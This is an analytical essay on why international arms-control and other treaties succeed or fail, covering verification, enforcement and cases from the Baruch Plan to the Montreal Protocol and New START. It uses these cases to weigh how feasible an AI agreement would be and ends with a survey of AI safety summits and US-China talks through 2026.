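Punishment is useful only if somebody notices the cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even countries that aren't cheating often can't safely let inspectors in. To check that a base has no banned weapons, inspectors have to see the base, and what they see may help their own government attack it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who comes to look at a battleship, sees the rest of the naval base on the way, and leaves with dust from the base on his shoes.

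Inspection under any agreement must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If a country would gain 3 from cheating successfully and lose 1 if caught, it cheats unless inspectors have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching it. If inspections that thorough would make an attack on the country worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both sides and they go on arming. A more decisive weapon makes successful cheating more valuable, so it requires more intrusive inspection. If the gain were 9 instead of 3, inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheat.

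Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that rivals could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing except whether a country was cheating. This holds even for a weapon that one of them could build quickly and the other could not counter. A cheater would then get only what it would have got without an agreement. Since an agreement saves both sides the cost of arming, it can always leave each of them slightly better off than that. The terms might be very unequal, though. A country whose rival was close to a decisive weapon might have to concede nearly everything the weapon could have won.

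The conflict between transparency and security is more severe for some weapons and countries than for others. Large objects that take years to build are easier to check than small ones that resemble civilian goods. For example, inspectors could verify a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants, but to verify a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases. Inspection is also less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories, because its rivals already know much of what an inspector would learn.

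An agreement on AI seems difficult to verify because companies can train a dangerous model on the same chips they use for ordinary products, and an inspector who learned enough to identify the model might also learn how to copy it.

Iraq before the 2003 war is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of concealing weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons in. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so full inspection could have led to his death. American officials took his refusal as evidence that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if inspection had been safe for Saddam. This is hard to establish, since some American leaders wanted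 to remove him for other reasons.

They find similar fears in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Rivals mostly limited weapons they could count from outside, such as battleships and missiles in fixed silos. The cases show the problem is common, but not how many agreements it prevented, because negotiators who disliked an agreement for other reasons could object to the inspections.

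### Do treaties achieve their aims?

These theories explain why agreements might be weak. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on what treaties have achieved. The review searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties, and combined 199 estimates from the 82 better ones, which covered 53 treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

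They also compared four features of the other treaties. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body, seemed to help. Few treaties provide for it, according to counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement | Measurable intended effect overall |
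|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

The advantage of trade treaties fits Barrett's argument, because a country can raise tariffs against one cheater and keep them low for everyone else, but it can't clean the air for everyone except a cheater. The finding about enforcement also agrees with Downs and colleagues, but the evidence is limited. Outside trade and finance, it comes from only two treaties, both environmental, and something else about them might explain their results.

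Some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and GATT membership with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

The main objection to all such comparisons is that governments choose which treaties to join. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* calls this perhaps the hardest obstacle, because researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random. A government might sign because it has already decided to reform, which makes the treaty look better than it is. It might also sign because its problem is getting worse, which makes the treaty look useless or harmful. Almost every country has joined the convention on children, so researchers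 have very few non-members to compare with members.

Trends over time cause another error. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that two steady trends can seem connected when neither causes the other. If human rights improve over several decades while more countries ratify a treaty, a careless researcher will credit the treaty. This error makes treaties look more effective, so correcting it would not make the review's finding on human rights treaties more favorable.

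Hoffman and colleagues put child labour and trade flows on a single scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A study with four times as much data will typically produce a Z-statistic twice as large for the same effect. Trade researchers can often use thousands of observations, while researchers studying security treaties may have only a few wars to compare. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore reflect the amount of data. But the team had listed comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of countries in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not choose them after seeing the results.

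The review's largest gap for a contest between two powers is that it included only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes bilateral arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. It is also hard to measure whether a security treaty prevented a war. The results are good evidence against expecting much from a broad treaty without enforcement, but they provide little evidence about whether two or three rivals could restrain one another. Poirier and Hoffman did find signs that smaller negotiating groups produce more effective treaties, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

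### How institutions might change behaviour

Many political scientists think this picture underrates institutions. Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998) recounts how, after the Second World War, scholars who explained world politics mainly by power pushed the study of compliance to the margins. Later researchers argued that law and institutions do affect how states behave. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gave one influential explanation. Institutions rarely force states to do anything, but they give them information about one another, agreed standards for judging behaviour, and a regular place to bargain. This makes it easier to notice cheating and reach new agreements. It also gives each state a reputation to lose, which matters when it will want something from the same partners later.

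The statistical dispute is partly about whether treaties change countries' behavior or merely attract countries that would have behaved well anyway. Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied that these countries differed from the others before they signed. In their response, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that selection is a real problem but argue that a treaty can have both effects.

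Suppose the countries that sign a treaty follow its rule 90 per cent of the time, and would have followed it 80 per cent of the time without the treaty. Countries that do not sign follow it 40 per cent of the time. Comparing the two groups suggests that the treaty raised compliance by 50 percentage points, when the actual increase was 10. The other 40 points are due to selection, because the countries that signed were already more likely to comply. The treaty still halved violations among its members, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

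The review by Hoffman and colleagues offers some support for the idea that contact between governments matters. In Hoffman's account, published by Democracy Without Borders, treaties' effects were largest when measured from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into legal force. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the negotiations may matter more than what follows. Officials who spend years negotiating may come to share expectations about how a responsible state behaves. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties just as they were about to change their behavior anyway, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

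Even a shallow agreement can be useful if it makes a deeper one possible later. GATT began in 1947 with modest rules and weak enforcement, and its members kept negotiating until they accepted much stricter ones. Political change can also create an opening. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can enable rivals to agree on arms control. The gradual route from GATT to the World Trade Organization took 47 years, however, and AI developers currently measure their leads in months.

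## What do the main historical cases of agreement and failure show?

Governments first tried to agree on limits for a possibly decisive weapon in 1946, when only one country had the atomic bomb. They failed, but other agreements before and after limited battleships, nuclear weapons, germ weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, with very mixed results. It helps to compare these cases by what was at stake, who could defect, how the others could check, and what happened.

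### The Baruch Plan

The question in 1946 was whether the United States and the Soviet Union would enter a nuclear arms race. Either could defect, the Soviet Union by secretly building a bomb and the United States by keeping the ones it had.

The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading adviser. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report's writers did not think inspection was enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. This would simplify checking, because any country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large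 head start if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress trusted him, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He left mining to private companies, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted no country to be able to veto that punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs last.

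Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. He proposed that every country promise not to make or use atomic weapons, to destroy its existing ones within three months, and to punish violators under its own laws. OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history of the Manhattan Project, adds that Gromyko wanted to consider controls only after the ban was in force. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

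Each side was asking the other to go first. If the United States destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then turned inspectors away, the United States would have given up its monopoly for nothing. The Soviet Union, by opening its territory first, would have shown American planners what to target while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, said the Soviets had only two cards in the talks, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. In his view, Baruch wanted them to give up both before deciding whether to continue the talks.

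Smaller steps might have helped. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first exchange scientific information, then admit inspectors while gradually disclosing more, and finally convert the bombs to peaceful uses. But small steps protect the two sides unequally, because a country that destroys its bombs one at a time can stop halfway and keep the rest, while a country that has revealed where its factories are can't take that information back.

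Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto, which the negotiators argued about at length, was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules were. Time's *Atomic Age: The Inflexibles* similarly criticized Baruch's demand for punishment, arguing that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished for it.

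The Soviet position on inspection shifted in late 1946. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Molotov, suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's terms. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

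Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors, many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and most expected to stay ahead for years. The two countries were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if something much larger had been different, for example if the two powers had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

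They also draw a more hopeful lesson from the fact that, within a year of Hiroshima, the only government with the bomb officially proposed handing it over to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. But support was thin, and by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Much of the later research treats the plan as a warning. A 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

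### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Such weapons might kill as many people as nuclear ones at a fraction of the cost. Any country with a drug industry could break the ban, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

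The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and governments that doubted this had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the convention for nearly all of its first 17 years in force.

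The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. Inspectors might have reassured them. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

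The convention may still have done some good. No government now claims a right to have germ weapons, and most countries seem never to have tried to build them. But it is hard to tell how many would have wanted them if the convention didn't exist, and without inspectors nobody can be sure how many are cheating.

### Counting battleships

Battleships were much easier to check. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building fleets they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and with a few exceptions agreed to start no new battleships for ten years.

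The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors because if one of its five signatories defected, the others would have had time to respond. A battleship took about three years to build, usually in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and one illegal ship of 35,000 tons would have increased Japan's battleship fleet by only 11 per cent.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States had two oceans to defend. With half its battleships in the Atlantic, the United States would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific, less than Japan. The powers also agreed not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Luck and espionage also helped. American codebreakers had read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegation and knew how much the delegation was allowed to concede.

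The limits on battleships lasted about 14 years, but navies competed in cruisers instead because the Washington treaty limited only the size of each cruiser and its guns. The powers had to negotiate a second treaty in London in 1930 to limit how many they built. The system ended for political reasons. Japanese officers who resented the unequal limits gained influence at home, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. At the end of 1934 it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid its size.

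The treaties saved a great deal of money, and the notice period gave the other navies warning that a race was coming. But the treaties did not remove the reasons for a race, and Japan's new leaders gave up little they valued by withdrawing.

### Two treaties about the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 both dealt with gases that mix throughout the atmosphere, so every country could hope to benefit from other countries' restraint. The Montreal Protocol nearly solved the problem it addressed, while the Kyoto Protocol achieved very little.

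Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Checking was fairly easy, because governments reported their emissions and reviewers could compare the reports with how much fuel each country burned. As a penalty, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes had to cut an additional 130 million in the next period. But it could escape the penalty by refusing to accept a limit for that period or by leaving the treaty.

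The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and the protocol set no limits for China or India. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal. The 36 countries that took part to the end all complied, although some had to buy emission permits from others. Compliance was easy for Russia and its neighbours because their industries had collapsed before they signed. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto fits the pattern of high compliance and low depth that Downs and colleagues describe.

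The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The first members agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and later agreed to ban them completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has joined. Production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

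One reason for the difference is that restraint was worth far more relative to its cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if others joined. The benefits of acting alone would therefore have been about 65 times the cost, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

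Substitutes also made it easier to limit CFCs. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits from 1986. It could make replacements, but they cost more than CFCs and would sell well only if governments limited CFCs.

Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, since they used few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators. The other members gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes. The fund has spent several billion dollars.

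Members also stopped trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the protocol. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for each country that has joined. It gains 5 by staying out when there are five members but loses 10 when there are twenty. In Barrett's climate example, staying out becomes more attractive as the coalition grows, but trade penalties reverse this.

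Atmospheric measurements provided a check on compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although official production was close to zero. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. China took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Some factories had cheated for years, but on too small a scale to undo the treaty's effect, and the other members had time to discover it.

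### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are now nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

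Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member with enough industry could break its promise, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts declared nuclear material to weapons. This did not stop Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

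Comparing the nine nuclear-armed states with the 15 or 20 that Kennedy warned of probably overstates what the treaty achieved. Early forecasts relied heavily on which countries were able to build a bomb, and many of those countries did not want one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as its government prepared to end apartheid and expected less danger from its neighbours. But the treaty probably made such decisions easier, because countries could be more confident that their neighbours were not building a bomb.

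The treaty is also very unequal. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) calls it fundamentally discriminatory, but nearly every country accepted it. The article also says that the Soviet Union proposed something very similar in 1947, and suggests that such a treaty in 1948 could have slowed or even prevented the arms race. This seems optimistic, since the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and would have had to stop.

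### American and Soviet arms treaties

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the closest precedent for an agreement between two leading powers. Both countries could cheat, and either might have hoped to gain a safe first strike. The 1972 SALT I agreements froze the number of missile launchers and allowed each side only a few missile defences, so that neither could expect to survive the other's retaliation. Both governments checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, concedes that the SALT agreements did not really reduce arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for treaties that did.

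Those reductions came after a change of leadership in Moscow. As Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. A year later in Reykjavik, they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but disagreed about American plans for missile defence. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, and each let the other's inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. The START I treaty of 1991 then required large cuts in long-range weapons. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though the end of the Cold War would probably have led to some of these cuts without a treaty.

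Not every agreement lasted. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that START II, signed in 1993, never took effect, and that a treaty that took effect in 2003 had weaker checks than START I. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they never resumed.

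New START expired on 5 February 2026. The nuclear experts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By August there was little sign of it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) reported that the two countries had no formal or informal arms control agreement for the first time since the 1970s, and a source in the Russian foreign ministry said they were not discussing one. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but the American government had shown no interest and wanted a better treaty that included China.

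Neither country is known to have exceeded the limits. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, told Kommersant in August that he had no information that the United States had done so, though there was plenty of evidence that it was preparing to expand its arsenal. Six months of restraint is weak evidence that the limits can last without a treaty, because both sides need time to put more warheads on their missiles, and without inspections each has to rely on its own intelligence.

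On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not compel anyone to do anything.

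More encouragingly, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that it will not discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump said China had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. The statement also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's words of 1985. Those came only two years before a treaty, but five nuclear powers said the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

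Other disputes also easily disrupt talks on nuclear weapons. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then refused to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off its arms control talks with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

### Technologies that people held back from

Restraint does not always need a treaty. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The group has investigated three of the cases in its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that using such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic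 would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives.

One geoengineering proposal is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A single large country might gain about $10 billion a year after costs, but nobody has done it. Until 2006, a taboo discouraged scientists from even publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year.

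Scientists tried twice after 2010 to arrange outdoor geoengineering experiments, but environmental groups campaigned against them and stopped both. Without experiments, governments don't know enough about the risks to go ahead, so blocking a small amount of research has been enough to prevent the technology's use. AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of climate change, which would make this restraint a serious mistake, but many climate scientists dispute that comparison.

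A taboo is also easy for one determined person to break. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* reports that the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. The releases were far too small to affect the climate. A project large enough to do so would need many aircraft and would be hard to keep secret.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, in case they created a dangerous germ. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The American government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following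 years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The pause was short, and it came before genetic engineering was an industry with money to lose. It also bound only people who cared what other scientists thought. While biologists were preparing for Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to use the same genetic methods for weapons.

Editing the genes of human embryos is a more recent example. The changes pass to later generations, and most countries with rules on the subject forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from his experiments, but nobody has announced another case since. Regulators did not catch him, though, and the world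 found out only when the news broke and he confirmed it. Countries also give up fairly little by banning the practice, since parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a ban does not leave a country behind its rivals in military power.

That last difference also applies to geoengineering. A country that waits while another cools the planet gets much of the benefit for free, whereas a country that waits during a race for a decisive weapon may lose everything.

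### What the successes have in common

| Case | At stake | Who could defect | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear arms race | United States, Soviet Union | Inspectors and international ownership (never tried) | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | Any country with a drug industry | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme for most of two decades |
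| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | The climate | Any large emitter | Reports and fuel statistics | Members complied, world emissions rose |
| Naval treaties, 1922 | Battleship fleets | Five navies | Watching shipyards | Held for about 14 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The ozone layer | Makers and users of CFCs | Reports and air samples | CFCs nearly eliminated |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Any industrial country | Inspectors | Nine nuclear powers, not 15 or 20 |
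| American-Soviet treaties, from 1972 | Size of nuclear arsenals | Two superpowers | Satellites, later inspectors | Large cuts, last treaty expired in 2026 |
| Pause on gene experiments, 1974 | Accidental epidemics | Any genetics laboratory | Colleagues and funders | Held until precautions were ready |
| Geoengineering | Risks of cooling the Earth | Any large country | Large projects would be visible | Not used |
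| Editing embryos | Inherited genetic changes | Any skilled clinic | Colleagues and ethics committees | Three known births |

The more successful treaties share three conditions. Members could usually detect serious cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. They gave up little by complying, as when substitutes replaced CFCs, or got something in return, as Japan did with American protection. A country that left had something to lose, such as trade, civilian nuclear technology or safety from an unlimited arms race.

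Each failure lacked at least one of these conditions. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not detect cheating. Kyoto Protocol members could, but cutting emissions was expensive and they could leave without penalty. The naval powers could watch one another's shipyards and save money by limiting their fleets. That arrangement lasted until Japan had a government that thought it would gain more from a larger fleet than it would lose in an arms race. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to forgo building a bomb while the United States kept its stockpile, and neither could check the other without serious risk.

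Good verification was therefore not enough by itself. Some agreements, such as SALT, also worked without strong enforcement. Each superpower could punish the other for breaking SALT only by building more weapons itself, but that threat was enough while both expected a renewed arms race to be expensive and neither expected to win it.

### Do these lessons apply to AI?

Ten cases are too few to establish what makes agreements work. Suppose someone tests ten possible explanations against three successes, and each explanation has a 50 per cent chance of fitting any one success by coincidence. The chance that a particular explanation fits all three is one in eight, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 74 per cent. Zaidi and Dafoe give a similar warning about their history of the Baruch Plan, since it covers a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They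 recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of drawing conclusions mainly from the outcome.

The cases are also not a random sample. Historians write more about famous treaties than about talks that never started. AI Impacts searches specifically for technologies that people resisted, so its list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. Famous failures can make failure look more common than it is, but secret violations have the opposite effect, because a treaty may look successful until a defector reveals them, as the Biological Weapons Convention might have in 1978.

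Another problem is that several agreements followed a near-disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and in 1963 they set up a hotline between their capitals and banned most nuclear tests. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. Kennedy thought the chance of war over Cuba had been between one in three and one in two. If each such crisis has a one-in-three chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of surviving four of them is only about 20 per cent. People can study only the crises that someone survived, so they may be too confident that a scare will lead to agreement in time.

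AI may not provide a useful warning. Zaidi and Dafoe note that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before the 1946 negotiations began, while the danger of an AI accident is more theoretical and harder to picture. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology is already valuable in many industries. CFCs were valuable too, but their makers could sell substitutes. AI developers would have an equivalent only if they could earn nearly as much from systems without the same danger.

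A small violation of an AI agreement may also matter more. A country that secretly deployed 100 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550 would have increased its deployed force by about 6 per cent and would still have faced certain retaliation. Additional weapons bring a country little once it can reliably strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage, so a developer that secretly broke an agreement for a few months might gain much more than a navy with one extra battleship.

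Software is also much harder to count than the missile silos and bombers that the arms treaties limited. A model's weights fit on a few portable drives, and no inspector can prove that a country has no other copies. The nearest equivalent to a silo is the data centre that trains or runs the model. A cap on data centres would limit how much AI a country could use at once, but counting them would not reveal better algorithms that let the same chips do more.

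Agreement is easier now in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that today's great powers know far more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and they argued in 2021 that relations were less hostile. AI researchers in different countries also read one another's work, while the Manhattan Project was secret. But successful agreements took years even in favourable conditions. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb.

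## How far have governments and AI developers coordinated so far?

Since 2023, governments and AI developers have created many ways to talk, some ways to share information and a few common standards, but hardly any binding limits. These arrangements differ in depth, meaning how much they make the parties change what they do. A government that agrees to talk only has to attend, while one that shares information gives away something a rival might use. Common standards go further by making everyone test or report in the same way, and a binding limit forbids something and penalises whoever does it.

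### Summits and United Nations bodies

The first summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on AI development. The most useful result was probably more information about the risks, because the governments backed a regular scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI models.

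In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network. Its members have since run joint tests, partly to find out whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. China was not a founding member. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a general statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned there against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with another voluntary declaration. None of these declarations gave anyone the power to check whether countries kept their commitments.

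In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly also created an annual meeting where governments discuss AI and a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence. Neither covers military AI, and the panel cannot inspect a company or require a government to do anything. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members.

The United States has also tried to stop others from building new institutions. Before a G20 meeting in September 2026, a White House official said it would ask the other members not to create any bodies to govern AI. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan thinks national regulators may treat its agreed language as a guide to what they can do. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

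G20 leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI and other new technologies are one of the meeting's three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank normally attend, but Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit* (2026) reported on 3 December that the United States had not invited them.

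### The American-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written account of the meeting.

In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised to create a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

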